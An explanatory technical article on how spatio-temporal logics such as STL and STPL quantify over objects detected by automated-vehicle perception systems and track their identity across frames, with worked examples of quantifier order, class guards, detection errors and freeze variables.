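# Quantifying over perceived objects and tracking their identity in spatio-temporal specifications

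## What a requirement about "every pedestrian" is checked against

A spatio-temporal specification is a precise statement about where things may be and when. In automated driving, a typical one begins as a sentence such as "every pedestrian stays at least 5 metres from the vehicle". Engineers translate the sentence into a formula of a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time. A program then checks the formula against the output of the vehicle's perception system, the software that turns camera images, lidar scans and radar returns into lists of nearby objects. To write the formula, engineers must decide whether "every pedestrian" means the people on the road, the entries in those lists, or the histories formed by linking entries over time. The same drive can satisfy the requirement on one reading and break it on another.

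The time-stamped sequence of lists is a *perception stream*. Each list is a *frame*, and one object in one frame is a *detection*. A detection has a *class* (pedestrian, cyclist, car), a *confidence* (an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely the class is to be right) and a *bounding box* (the rectangle or 3D box that encloses the object). Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, work through a small real example of six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, processed by the object detector SqueezeDet. In the first frame, SqueezeDet detects a car with confidence 0.88, a cyclist with 0.75 and two pedestrians with 0.63 and 0.64.

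A detection contains nothing that links it to a detection in another frame. A separate component, the *tracker*, links detections across frames by giving them the same *identifier*, usually a number. Detections that share an identifier form a *track*. In the experiments in *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021), for instance, a neural network called YOLO outputs the boxes for each image, and a tracking program then attaches the identifiers.

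The invented stream below has four frames, half a second apart. It lists each object's distance from the vehicle instead of its box. That distance has to come from 3D boxes or a depth estimate, because the boxes in the KITTI example are in pixels rather than metres.

| Frame | Time (s) | Identifier | Class | Confidence | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 7 | pedestrian | 0.91 | 9.0 |
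| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | pedestrian | 0.88 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | car | 0.93 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 | cyclist | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 8 | car | 0.95 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7 | pedestrian | 0.84 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8 | car | 0.94 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 9 | pedestrian | 0.71 | 11.0 |

If the requirement is about detections, this stream satisfies it, because no row with the class "pedestrian" has a distance below 5. If it is about tracks, and covers every track that has the class "pedestrian" at some point, the stream violates it, because track 7 comes within 4.5 metres in frame 2. If it is about people, the table isn't enough to determine whether the requirement holds. Track 7 may be one person whom the detector misclassified for a moment, or a pedestrian and a passing cyclist whom the tracker merged into one track. The table also has no row for a child behind a parked van, two metres from the bumper.

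Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite a real case of such unstable classes, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not settle on one class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path. In the paper's KITTI frames, which span a fifth of a second, the class of the object with identifier 2 changes from cyclist to pedestrian and back twice.

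An identifier can also switch from one person to another. In the same data, where the researchers assigned identifiers by hand, identifier 3 marks a pedestrian between pixels 522 and 632 in the first frame and between pixels 877 and 972 in the next, almost exactly where identifier 4 was in the first frame. Identifier 3 very probably refers to two different people.

Human annotations don't fully match the people in a scene either. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treated a dataset's "ground truth" labels as another stream to check and found inconsistent labels in public driving data.

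### Always, eventually, next, until

A temporal logic evaluates a formula at a position in the stream, and the formula's value at frame 0 is the verdict for the whole stream. The condition *near* holds in a frame when some detected object, of any class, is less than 5 metres away. In the invented stream, it holds only in frame 2.

"Always" requires a condition to hold in the current frame and every later one. "Eventually" requires it to hold in the current frame or a later one, and "next" requires it to hold in the following frame. "Until" joins two conditions, and *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual definition: $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ holds at frame $t$ if there is a frame $j \ge t$ where $\psi$ holds, and $\varphi$ holds in every frame from $t$ up to $j-1$. The table works through one formula for each operator. Its last row reads "no car is in the frame until some object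 is nearer than 8 metres".

| Formula | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *near* | false | false | true | false |
| always not *near* | false | false | false | true |
| eventually *near* | true | true | true | false |
| next *near* | false | true | false | false |
| no car until nearer than 8 m | true | true | true | true |

The last row depends on which version of "until" is used. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) notes that versions differ on whether the first condition must still hold at the moment the second becomes true. In the invented stream, the car appears in frame 1, which is also the frame in which object 7 first comes nearer than 8 metres. The definition above allows this, but the stricter version still requires "no car" in frame 1, which makes the whole row false.

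Because recordings are finite, the temporal operators need a rule for the end of the recording. "Eventually" gets a strong reading, so the formula is false if the condition has not occurred by the last frame. "Always" gets a weak reading, so the formula is true if no frame violates the condition. "Next" is used with both readings. The ordinary operator is false in the last frame because no next frame exists, while Hekmatnejad and colleagues also use a weak "next" that does not fail there. Under the ordinary operator, any formula of the form "always, next, ..." is therefore false on every finite recording. For example, every frame after the first in the invented stream contains a car, yet "always, next, a car is in the frame" is false. With the weak "next" it is true, as expected.

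These operators describe order but not duration. For a requirement in seconds, the engineer adds an interval. At frame 0 of the invented stream, "eventually *near*, within 1 second" is true, but it is false with half a second. An interval can also count frames, which gives a different requirement when the frame rate varies. Past-time versions of the operators ("previous", "since") suit live checking because they need only data that has already arrived.

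### Monitoring a stream and proving a property

*Monitoring* means evaluating a formula on a recorded or live stream. In *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, Maler and Ničković treat the system as a black box that produces a finite set of behaviours, and the monitor compares each one with the specification. This catches faults but guarantees nothing about unrecorded behaviours.

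For simple programs and digital circuits, engineers can prove in advance that every possible behaviour is correct. For systems that interact with the physical world, Bartocci and colleagues call complete formal verification "impossible, if not meaningless", because no practically exact model of the surroundings exists. Learned perception adds another obstacle. According to Arizona State University's patent document *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, nobody can feasibly specify in the abstract what correct behaviour is for a component based on a learned model. Without such a specification, engineers cannot prove the component correct, but they can still monitor it with partial checks, such as a limit on how often an object may change class.

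A violation of the 5-metre requirement is therefore permanent, but even if the requirement holds over four frames, a fifth can still violate it. With "eventually", one frame can satisfy the requirement permanently, and until that happens a later frame still might. Some monitors return a third verdict, "inconclusive", while the stream is still running.

Offline monitoring works on a finished recording, so the monitor can check a formula about the future by reading later frames. Online monitoring runs alongside the system. The PerceMon tool of Balakrishnan and colleagues keeps a buffer of frames whose size depends on how far into the past and future the formula refers. If a formula needs two future frames, its verdict comes two frames late.

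### Why a fixed list of signals is not enough

The most popular language for monitoring physical systems is Signal Temporal Logic (STL). Maler and Ničković, who introduced it, had electronic circuits in mind. In one of their example requirements, the magnitude $|x|$ of a voltage-like signal must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, $|x|$ must drop below 1 within 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The input to such a formula is a vector of $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ real-valued ones. Both numbers are fixed before monitoring begins, which suits a circuit with a known set of wires.

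With one pedestrian, the 5-metre requirement fits this mould. Let $d$ be the distance and write $\Box$ for "always":

$$\Box\,(d \ge 5).$$

With three pedestrians, the formula becomes $\Box\,(d_1 \ge 5 \wedge d_2 \ge 5 \wedge d_3 \ge 5)$. But the invented stream has one pedestrian detection in frame 0, none in frame 2 and two in frame 3, and no formula of this form fits all three frames. Real data fluctuate more, with 4, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 detections in the six KITTI frames. Balakrishnan and colleagues state that STL can handle a fixed number of objects per frame, with a variable for each property of each object, but gives no way to build a monitor for arbitrarily many. Researchers at Arizona State University likewise identify the changing number of objects as what sets perception monitoring apart from STL monitoring.

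One workaround is to reserve 50 slots, each with a distance and an "occupied" flag, and write one long formula over all of them. The requirement then doesn't cover a 51st pedestrian, and a rule about the gap between any two objects would need 1,225 distance signals. Worse, the formula still depends on a tracker to decide which object goes in which slot. If slot 2 holds one person now and another half a second later, a formula that compares slot 2's current and past values compares two different people, and the error can't be detected from the formula.

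A neater approach is to compute the distance to the nearest pedestrian in each frame and evaluate the STL formula on that single signal. This fully captures the 5-metre requirement if we read it as a statement about detections. It does not work for requirements that concern one object at two times, such as "no object changes class". The preprocessing program could also output a true-or-false signal for such a requirement, but then the program's code would define the requirement and the formula would only check that the signal is true.

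STL remains in wide use where a finite list is enough. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) monitor past-time STL from camera images in Waymo driving data, using formulas that draw on a finite dictionary of temporal conditions. Other researchers have extended STL. One extension, STL-GO, quantifies over the agents in a network and can count an agent's neighbours. Its intended uses include robot swarms and sensor networks. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (2026) takes STL-GO as its main subject.

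### From TQTL to STPL

The main line of work on camera-based driving instead developed three closely related logics. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), from 2018, added "for every object" and "for some object", which range over the objects in a frame, and functions that look up an object's class, confidence or bounding box. It builds on an older logic, Timed Propositional Temporal Logic, whose variables can store a moment in time so that a formula can refer back to it. Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues (2019), in *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems*, applied TQTL to the output of YOLO and SqueezeDet and argued that it gives useful information even without ground-truth labels. Spatio-temporal Quality Logic (STQL), which PerceMon implements and credits to Mohammad Hekmatnejad's 2021 doctoral thesis, added geometry by treating bounding boxes as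 sets of points, so a formula can intersect two boxes or compare their areas. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) came out as a preprint in 2022 and in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in February 2024, as *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems*. It added set operations over time, which can find, for example, the region that an object's boxes share across several frames. It also extends to 3D, where a formula can require every box to contain at least one lidar point. Unlike TQTL, which returns a number for how well a stream meets a formula, STPL returns only true or false.

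TQTL and STPL both take the identifiers as given. Work from Arizona State University calls it a necessary assumption that each object keeps one unique identifier through the whole stream. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume the same of the tracker, but add that only some requirements depend on it. The 5-metre requirement about detections does not, so its verdict would stay the same if the identifier column were erased from the invented stream. The version about tracks can't be evaluated without that column. Hekmatnejad and colleagues write that relaxing the assumption in general would require adding probabilistic reasoning to the logic, which they leave out of scope.

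## Which objects "every" and "some" cover in each frame

Even the version of the 5-metre requirement that needs no tracker depends on what "every" ranges over. In STPL it ranges over the list for one frame and nothing else. Write $I_t$ for the set of identifiers in frame $t$. Hekmatnejad and colleagues define "for some object" as a disjunction, a chain of "or"s with one term per identifier in the current frame:

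$$\exists id.\,\varphi(id)\ \text{ at frame } t \;=\; \bigvee_{k \in I_t} \varphi(k)\ \text{ at frame } t.$$

They define "for every object" as "not, for some object, not", which turns the "or"s into "and"s:

$$\forall id.\,\varphi(id)\ \text{ at frame } t \;=\; \bigwedge_{k \in I_t} \varphi(k)\ \text{ at frame } t.$$

In frame 3 of the invented stream, $I_3 = \{7, 8, 9\}$, so "Every object is at least 5 metres away" expands to $6.0 \ge 5$ and $10.0 \ge 5$ and $11.0 \ge 5$, which is true. The expansion has no term for the child behind the parked van, because the child is not in $I_3$.

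In a per-frame formula, identifiers serve only as names for rows, even when the formula compares two of them. One of the STPL requirements is that at some point two different objects have the same class. With $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $C$ for the class, it reads

$$\Diamond\,\exists a.\,\exists b.\,(a \ne b \wedge C(a) = C(b)).$$

Without $a \ne b$, both variables could pick the same row, and any frame with a detection in it would satisfy the formula.

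In an empty frame, "some" becomes an "or" with no terms, which is false, and "every" becomes an "and" with no terms, which is true. So "some object is nearer than 5 metres" is false, while "every object is at least 5 metres away" and "every object is nearer than 5 metres" are both true. On an empty road, "every object is at least 5 metres away" is the right verdict. But a camera with mud on its lens may produce the same empty list of objects, and a stream made up entirely of empty frames satisfies "always, every pedestrian is at least 5 metres away". Adding "always, some object is in the frame" doesn't help much, because an empty road violates that too. To tell an empty road from a blocked camera, the monitor needs a signal from outside the list, such as a fault report from the camera.

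### "Always, for every" against "for every, always"

Because the list changes from frame to frame, the order of the quantifier and the temporal operator matters. Suppose that pedestrian 9, who first appears in frame 3 of the invented stream, is 3.0 metres away instead of 11.0. The distances are then:

| Identifier | Frame 0 | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 (as cyclist) | 6.0 |
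| 8 (car) | – | 14.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 9 | – | – | – | 3.0 |

Let $d$ be the distance from the vehicle, and compare

$$\Box\,\forall id.\,(C(id) = \text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow d(id) \ge 5)$$

with

$$\forall id.\,\Box\,(C(id) = \text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow d(id) \ge 5).$$

If "always" comes first, the monitor reads a new list of objects in every frame and so checks every filled cell of the table. Pedestrian 9 violates the formula in frame 3. If "for every" comes first, the monitor picks its objects once, in frame 0, where the list contains only object 7, so it checks only the top row. Object 7 is never a pedestrian nearer than 5 metres, so the formula is true even though a pedestrian stands 3 metres from the vehicle. This order also makes the formula cross-frame, because the monitor needs the tracker to find object 7 again in each later frame.

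Hekmatnejad and colleagues write two formulas for their requirement that all cars keep a fixed position relative to the vehicle. The first starts with the quantifier and covers only the objects in the first frame. The second puts "always" before the quantifier, so it also covers objects that arrive later.

The order of "some" and "eventually" also matters. "Eventually, some object is a car" is true of the invented stream, because a car appears in frame 1. "Some object is eventually a car" is false at frame 0, because the only object in that frame is object 7, which is never a car. The STPL paper says that "eventually" can move behind the quantifiers in the same-class formula above without changing the result. This is correct for the paper's six KITTI frames, because frame 0 already contains two pedestrians, but it isn't correct in general under the paper's definition of the quantifier.

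Engineers used to STL could easily miss this, because with a fixed list of signals, every row of the table is full and both orders check the same cells.

### Class guards

STPL's quantifiers cover all objects in the frame, so "every pedestrian" needs a *class guard*, the "if it is a pedestrian, then" part of the formulas above. When the guard is false, the whole "if… then" statement is true, so a car 3 metres away doesn't violate a rule about pedestrians.

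With "some", the class condition should be joined to the rest of the formula by "and", as in "some object is a pedestrian and is nearer than 5 metres". If it is written with "if" instead, as in "for some object, if it is a pedestrian, then it is nearer than 5 metres", the formula is true whenever the frame contains anything that isn't a pedestrian. In frame 1 of the invented stream, the car 14 metres away makes it true.

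One of the two formulas that Balakrishnan and colleagues use to test PerceMon mistakenly combines "some" with "if". It is meant to require that each object's box overlaps its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%. As written, it requires only that for *some* object in the previous frame, *if* it has the same identifier, then the boxes overlap. Any object with a different identifier makes this true, even if the required overlap is missing. Replacing "if" with "and" would make the formula work for objects that were already there, but it would fail for every new arrival. Replacing "some" with "every" instead would also let new arrivals pass. The mistake has little effect on the paper's results, which are computation times, not verdicts.

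Guards often include a confidence threshold, and changing it by 0.01 can change the verdict. Another STPL requirement says that a pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.8 must remain a pedestrian, with confidence above 0.7 and no overlapping box, for the next second. The KITTI frames satisfy it only vacuously, because the highest confidence for a pedestrian is exactly 0.80, in frame 4. With a threshold of 0.79, the guard would be true for that detection, and the formula would fail one frame later, when the object with the same identifier is a cyclist with confidence 0.62.

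### Missed, false and misclassified objects

When the detector misses a pedestrian, the terms that "every" joins with "and" are reduced by one, so the formula becomes easier to satisfy. A false detection adds a term to "some", which also makes the formula easier to satisfy because "some" is true if any one of its terms is true. The table shows which way each error can change the verdict in a single frame.

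| Error | "Every pedestrian is at least 5 m away" | "Some pedestrian is nearer than 5 m" |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a pedestrian | wrongly true | wrongly false |
| Detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there | wrongly false | wrongly true |
| Detector classes a pedestrian as a cyclist | wrongly true | wrongly false |
| Detector classes a cyclist as a pedestrian | wrongly false | wrongly true |

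"Always" and "eventually" leave these directions of error unchanged, but a formula with nested quantifiers can err in both directions. For example, "every trailer has some lorry within 3 metres of it" can become wrongly true if the detector misses a trailer and wrongly false if it misses a lorry.

In the KITTI detections that Hekmatnejad and colleagues list, the formula "every cyclist has confidence above 0.7" is true in frames 0, 2 and 4 and false in frames 1, 3 and 5. Of the three frames where it is true, only frame 0 has a detected cyclist, with confidence 0.75. The formula is true in frame 2 because the detector classed the cyclist as a pedestrian, and in frame 4 because it drew no box around the cyclist, though nearly identical boxes appear 0.04 seconds before and after. Both errors are worse than the low confidence that makes the formula false in frames 1, 3 and 5.

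The same data probably contain a false detection. In frame 3 the detector reports a car, with confidence 0.58, in a box 78 pixels wide and 195 tall. The box is an odd shape for a car and lies over a pedestrian's box, and no car appears there in any other frame. The paper doesn't call it an error. Even if the detection is false, it would satisfy "eventually, some car is to the right of pixel 900", and it is the only detection in the six frames that would.

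A single missed frame in a long approach may not matter much to "always, every", because the frames on either side will usually reveal the violation. Repeated misses are worse. If a pedestrian never enters the list, "always, every pedestrian is at least 5 metres away" stays true even when the car hits them. Balakrishnan and colleagues write that detectors frequently miss objects in consecutive frames, and some causes of a miss last as long as the encounter. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Honda CR-V and Mazda CX-5 didn't slow when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, while the Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one of its runs. The institute measured braking, not detection, so a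 missed detection is an inference, though its researcher thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. AASHTO Journal's article *AAA* reports that in night-time tests by the motoring organisation AAA, the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

A wrong class can have the same effect while the object is in plain view. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. It classed her first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Streetsblog USA (2019) quotes the agency's finding that the system "never classified her as a pedestrian". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that, by design, the software could not class anyone as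 a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The guarded 5-metre rule is true in every frame of that stream, including the one in which the car hits her at 39 mph.

Without the guard, the rule would have been false just before the impact, but too late to serve as a warning, because a car at 39 mph covers 5 metres in under 0.3 seconds. The unguarded rule is also false whenever the vehicle passes a parked car. A guard that lists several classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist and unknown, is a compromise that would have covered part of the Tempe approach, but not the frames in which the system classified her as a vehicle.

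### From detections to people

Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume for their example formulas that the "Object detector always detects objects". They say others can relax this assumption, though this makes the requirements more complex. The assumption fails in frame 4 of their own data, where a cyclist is missing. It also doesn't limit how far a detection may be from the real object, and a rule in metres needs such a limit.

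A usable condition has a number in it. Let $p$ be a pedestrian's true position and $q$ the position of a detection in the same frame, both relative to the vehicle. Suppose that

*every real pedestrian has a detection within $e$ metres of their true position.*

The distance to the detection is at most the distance to the person plus the gap between them:

$$|q| \le |p| + |q - p| \le |p| + e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |p| \ge |q| - e.$$

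Under this condition, if every detection is at least $5 + e$ metres away, every real pedestrian is at least 5 metres away. The monitor therefore checks the stricter formula, with the $5 + e$ bound, on the stream of detections.

With $e = 0.4$, the threshold is 5.4 metres. In frame 3 of the original invented stream, the nearest detection is at 6.0 metres, so the frame passes and no pedestrian is nearer than 5.6 metres. Frames 0 and 1 also pass. Frame 2 fails because it has a detection at 4.5 metres. If a real person is within 0.4 metres of that detection, they are between 4.1 and 4.9 metres away and the requirement is broken. A detection at 5.2 metres would also fail the stricter formula, but the person could be anywhere from 4.8 to 5.6 metres away, so failing it doesn't prove a violation. Such inconclusive failures are more common with a worse detector. With $e = 1.2$, the threshold rises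 to 6.2 metres and frame 3 fails too.

The condition doesn't require a separate detection for each person or involve identifiers. False detections can't violate it, although they can make the stricter formula fail when it shouldn't. If the formula has a guard, wrong classes can invalidate the argument, because the monitor skips the nearby detection unless its class is "pedestrian".

The condition is also stronger than the 5-metre rule needs. Somebody 40 metres away satisfies the rule whether or not the detector finds them, so only pedestrians nearer than 5 metres need a detection within $e$. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar restriction in a safety case about a stopped car ahead, where a missed detection counts as hazardous only inside a region of interest. The child behind the van is inside any such region but has no detection nearby, so the condition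 still fails with any sensible margin.

Even if the condition holds in every frame, it may fail between frames. If the distance between a pedestrian and the vehicle changes by at most $v$ metres per second and frames are $\Delta t$ seconds apart, the pedestrian can be at most $v\,\Delta t/2$ metres nearer between two frames than in the closer of the two. Adding this margin to the threshold checked in each frame ensures that the original condition also holds between frames. At 10 metres per second, the margin is 2.5 metres for the invented stream's half-second frames, but only 0.2 metres at 25 frames per second.

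"Some" needs the condition in the opposite direction. Suppose a test drive counts only if a pedestrian comes within 5 metres at some point. To conclude from the stream that one did, an engineer needs *every pedestrian detection to have a real pedestrian within $e$ metres of it*. Then $|p| \le |q| + e$, so a pedestrian detection within $5 - e$ metres (4.6 metres if $e = 0.4$) implies a real pedestrian within 5 metres. This conclusion holds even if some pedestrians go undetected, but a single false detection can make it wrong.

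Both conditions are simple cases of what *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) calls a perception contract, which assigns a set of permitted perception outputs to each true state of the system. The real outputs must fall inside this set, at least in some range of environments, and the whole system must remain safe whichever permitted output it receives.

### How large the margin is in practice

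Average scores don't show whether the condition holds. Suppose a detector finds a given pedestrian in 99% of frames and its misses are independent. It then has only about a 37% chance of finding them in all 100 frames of a four-second video at 25 frames per second. The average also doesn't show which objects the detector misses. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety score for perception systems, notes that systems with high precision and recall can still make errors that lead to severe accidents.

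In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) measured a margin directly for a four-legged robot that walks around chairs. They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an error margin from errors on known examples. For each simulated calibration room, they found the smallest margin that made the detector's boxes enclose every chair from every sampled robot position. They then took a margin large enough for 85% of rooms, which was 0.73 metres on each side of a box. A monitor could check the plain 5 metres against these enlarged boxes. As a single radius $e$ on the ground, the margin is 1.03 metres, because a box's corner moves outwards in two directions.

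With the worst-case margin, the robot avoided the chairs in 90% of trials across 30 real layouts. The researchers also calibrated a margin on errors averaged over robot positions, which was 0.02 metres. With this second margin, the robot mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The worst-case margin suits a formula with "always" because it covers a whole visit to a room rather than one frame at a time. However, the chairs stood still and the calibration counted only objects within the robot's view, whereas pedestrians move and may be hidden behind vans.

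*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges ellipsoids around obstacles by the same method. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes margins calibrated separately for each class, so pedestrians and lorries can have different margins.

The method can also loosen the class guard. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) gives each detection a set of possible classes, calibrated to contain the true one at a chosen rate. A guard could then check whether *pedestrian* is among an object's possible classes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues sketch a similar extension of STPL, in which an object can have several classes, but leave it for future work.

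These guarantees are weaker than "always, every" needs. They hold on average over images, and Andéol and colleagues state that none holds for each image. If an engineer allows a 5% error rate for the margins and 5% for the classes, the joint rate can reach 10%. If one bad object makes the whole image count as an error, up to 2.5 images per second can be wrong on average at 25 frames per second. One of their calibration targets for the number of boxes requires only as many boxes as there are real objects, regardless of their location, so a false detection on the pavement can make up for a missed pedestrian on the road.

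A monitor that spots the detector's failures while the vehicle is driving would help, but building one is also hard. *TRIM* (2026) looks for such failures in the internal activations of a 3D object detector. Its strongest version has a false-alarm rate of 24% when set to catch half of the failures and 64% when set to catch 90%. When set to catch 99%, every version tested has a false-alarm rate above 90%.

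## How a formula follows one object from frame to frame

A requirement such as "no object changes class" needs a formula that refers to the same object in more than one frame. In STPL, a variable stores the object's identifier, and the monitor looks up that identifier in later frames.

### What a variable stores

While an STPL monitor evaluates a formula, it keeps two tables, which Hekmatnejad and colleagues call $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$. For each object variable, $\epsilon$ holds an identifier, and $\zeta$ holds either a frame number or a blank. The engineer chooses between them when writing the quantifier:

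- $\exists id$ puts the chosen object's identifier in $\epsilon$ and leaves $\zeta$ blank.
- $\exists id@x$ puts the identifier in $\epsilon$ and the current frame number in $\zeta$. It also saves the frame number under the name $x$, so that the formula can measure the time elapsed since then.

"For every" has the same two versions. Writing $@x$ makes $id$ a *freeze variable*, and this matters as soon as the formula asks for an attribute such as the class:

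$$C(id)\ \text{at frame } t \;=\; \text{class of object } \epsilon(id)\ \text{in frame } \begin{cases} \zeta(id) & \text{if } \zeta(id) \text{ holds a frame number,} \\ t & \text{if } \zeta(id) \text{ is blank.} \end{cases}$$

Confidences, distances and bounding boxes work the same way. The equality $a = b$ is true if $\epsilon$ maps both variables to the same identifier, regardless of the frame.

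The core of the STPL requirement that an object keeps its class is

$$\Box\,\forall a@x.\,\Box\,\forall b.\,(a = b \Rightarrow C(a) = C(b)).$$

In frame 0 of the invented stream, the outer quantifier can pick only object 7, so the monitor sets $\epsilon(a) = 7$ and $\zeta(a) = 0$. The inner "always" then steps through the frames. In each one, $b$ takes every identifier in the current list, with $\zeta(b)$ blank. When $b$ is 8 or 9, $a = b$ is false and the "if… then" statement is true. When $b$ is 7, the monitor compares two classes:

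| Current frame | $C(a)$, read in frame 0 | $C(b)$, read in the current frame | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pedestrian | pedestrian | yes |
| 1 | pedestrian | pedestrian | yes |
| 2 | pedestrian | cyclist | no |
| 3 | pedestrian | pedestrian | yes |

The formula is false in frame 2, as it should be. Without the $@x$, $\zeta(a)$ would be blank and the monitor would read $C(a)$ in the current frame too. In frame 2 it would then compare "cyclist" with "cyclist". Since $a$ and $b$ have the same identifier and the monitor looks both up in the same frame, that version is true of every possible stream. It is still well-formed, so the monitor gives no warning.

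With only a few classes, an engineer could avoid freezing by writing one rule per class, such as "if an object is a pedestrian now, it is a pedestrian whenever it appears later". That doesn't work for numbers such as confidence. Another STPL requirement says that an object's confidence must not fall by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the frame rate drops below 10 frames per second during the first second. Its formula freezes $a$ and checks whether the later confidence $P(b)$ is below $0.9 \times P(a)$.

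In the KITTI frames, the confidence for object 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.57 between frames 0 and 1, below the limit of 0.675. The frame rate is 25 frames per second, so the exception doesn't apply and the drop is a violation. The same object's confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.62 at the end of the recording, which is a second violation, though Hekmatnejad and colleagues give the first as the only one.

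### Freezing an object by accident

A frozen variable stores an object's earlier state and doesn't update as the object moves. If $a$ is frozen, "always, $d(a) > 5$" checks the same stored distance at every frame, even if the object is now in front of the bumper. The class formula therefore needs two variables, a frozen one for the old value and an unfrozen one for the new value, with $a = b$ to connect them.

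The mistake is easy to make, and the STPL paper makes it in an introductory example. The requirement is that some car in the current frame will have a confidence above 0.9 within 1.5 seconds. With the time limit attached to "eventually", it reads

$$\exists id.\,(C(id) = \text{car} \wedge \Diamond_{[0,1.5]}\,P(id) > 0.9).$$

The paper then rewrites it with a stored time, where $\tau$ is the current time and $\tau - x$ is the time since frame $x$:

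$$\exists id@x.\,(C(id) = \text{car} \wedge \Diamond(\tau - x \le 1.5 \wedge P(id) > 0.9)).$$

The paper presents the formula with $@x$ and the formula with a time limit on "eventually" as the same requirement, but they differ under its own definitions. The $@x$ freezes the car as well as the clock, so $P(id)$ is always the confidence in the first frame. In the KITTI data, frame 0 contains one car, with confidence 0.88, and its confidence reaches 0.92 in frame 3, 0.12 seconds later. The formula with the time limit is therefore true, and the one with $@x$ is false.

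To fix the rewritten version, the engineer has to store the time without freezing the car. STPL has an operator for this, written $x.$, which saves the current frame under the name $x$ and does nothing else:

$$x.\,\exists id.\,(C(id) = \text{car} \wedge \Diamond(\tau - x \le 1.5 \wedge P(id) > 0.9)).$$

The paper's general rules for translating time limits into STPL also use the plain $x.$ operator.

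PerceMon's definitions differ from STPL's, although the two papers share much of their notation. In PerceMon's appendix, $\zeta$ holds the identifiers, $\epsilon$ holds stored times and frames, and no table links an object to the frame in which the quantifier picked it. The monitor always reads classes and confidences in the current frame, so the two-variable class formula can never fail, and the engineer has to go back to writing one rule per class. The appendix doesn't specify which frame to read for bounding boxes, but PerceMon's formula about overlapping boxes only makes sense if each box comes from the frame in which the quantifier picked the object.

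### When the object is no longer in the list

An unfrozen variable can hold an identifier that the current frame doesn't contain. This can't happen in a per-frame formula, which uses each object only in the frame it came from. Under STPL's rule for cross-frame formulas, a basic predicate, such as $C(id) = \text{car}$, $P(id) > 0.9$ or a comparison of distances, is false if the identifier is not in the frame.

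Suppose the invented stream has one more frame, at 2.0 seconds, in which the detector no longer finds pedestrian 9. In frame 3 this pedestrian was 11 metres away. To say that pedestrian 9 stays more than 5 metres away from then on, an engineer could write $\Box\,(d(a) > 5)$ or $\Box\,\neg(d(a) \le 5)$, where $a$ holds the identifier 9 and $\neg$ means "not".

| Formula | Frame 3 (11 m) | Frame 4 (absent) | "Always", from frame 3 |
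|---|---|---|---|
| $d(a) > 5$ | true | false | false |
| $\neg(d(a) \le 5)$ | true | true | true |

The two formulas agree while the pedestrian is in the list. In frame 4, the pedestrian has walked out of view, so $d(a) > 5$ and $d(a) \le 5$ are both false. "Always more than 5" therefore fails, while "always not 5 or less" holds. "Eventually" has the same problem in reverse. $\Diamond\,\neg(d(a) > 5)$ becomes true in frame 4 even for a pedestrian who never came nearer than 11 metres, so it is not a reliable test for a close encounter.

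Replacing $\neg(d \le 5)$ with $d > 5$ can therefore change a formula's verdict. A program that simplifies formulas automatically could also change the verdict this way, unless its programmer accounted for the rule about absent objects.

This rule also affects class guards. In "for every object, always, if it is a pedestrian, then it is at least 5 metres away", the guard is false once the object has gone, so an object can leave the view without violating the formula. Without the guard, every object that leaves violates it. A guard containing "not" can cause a violation by an object it was meant to exclude. In "for every object, always, if it is not a car, then it is at least 5 metres away", $C(id) = \text{car}$ becomes false when a car leaves the view, so the guard "not a car" becomes true. The distance condition is also false, so the car violates the formula.

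It is safer to write the treatment of absent objects into the formula. A second variable does this without relying on the special rule:

$$\Box\,\forall b.\,(b = a \Rightarrow d(b) > 5) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \Box\,\exists b.\,(b = a \wedge d(b) > 5).$$

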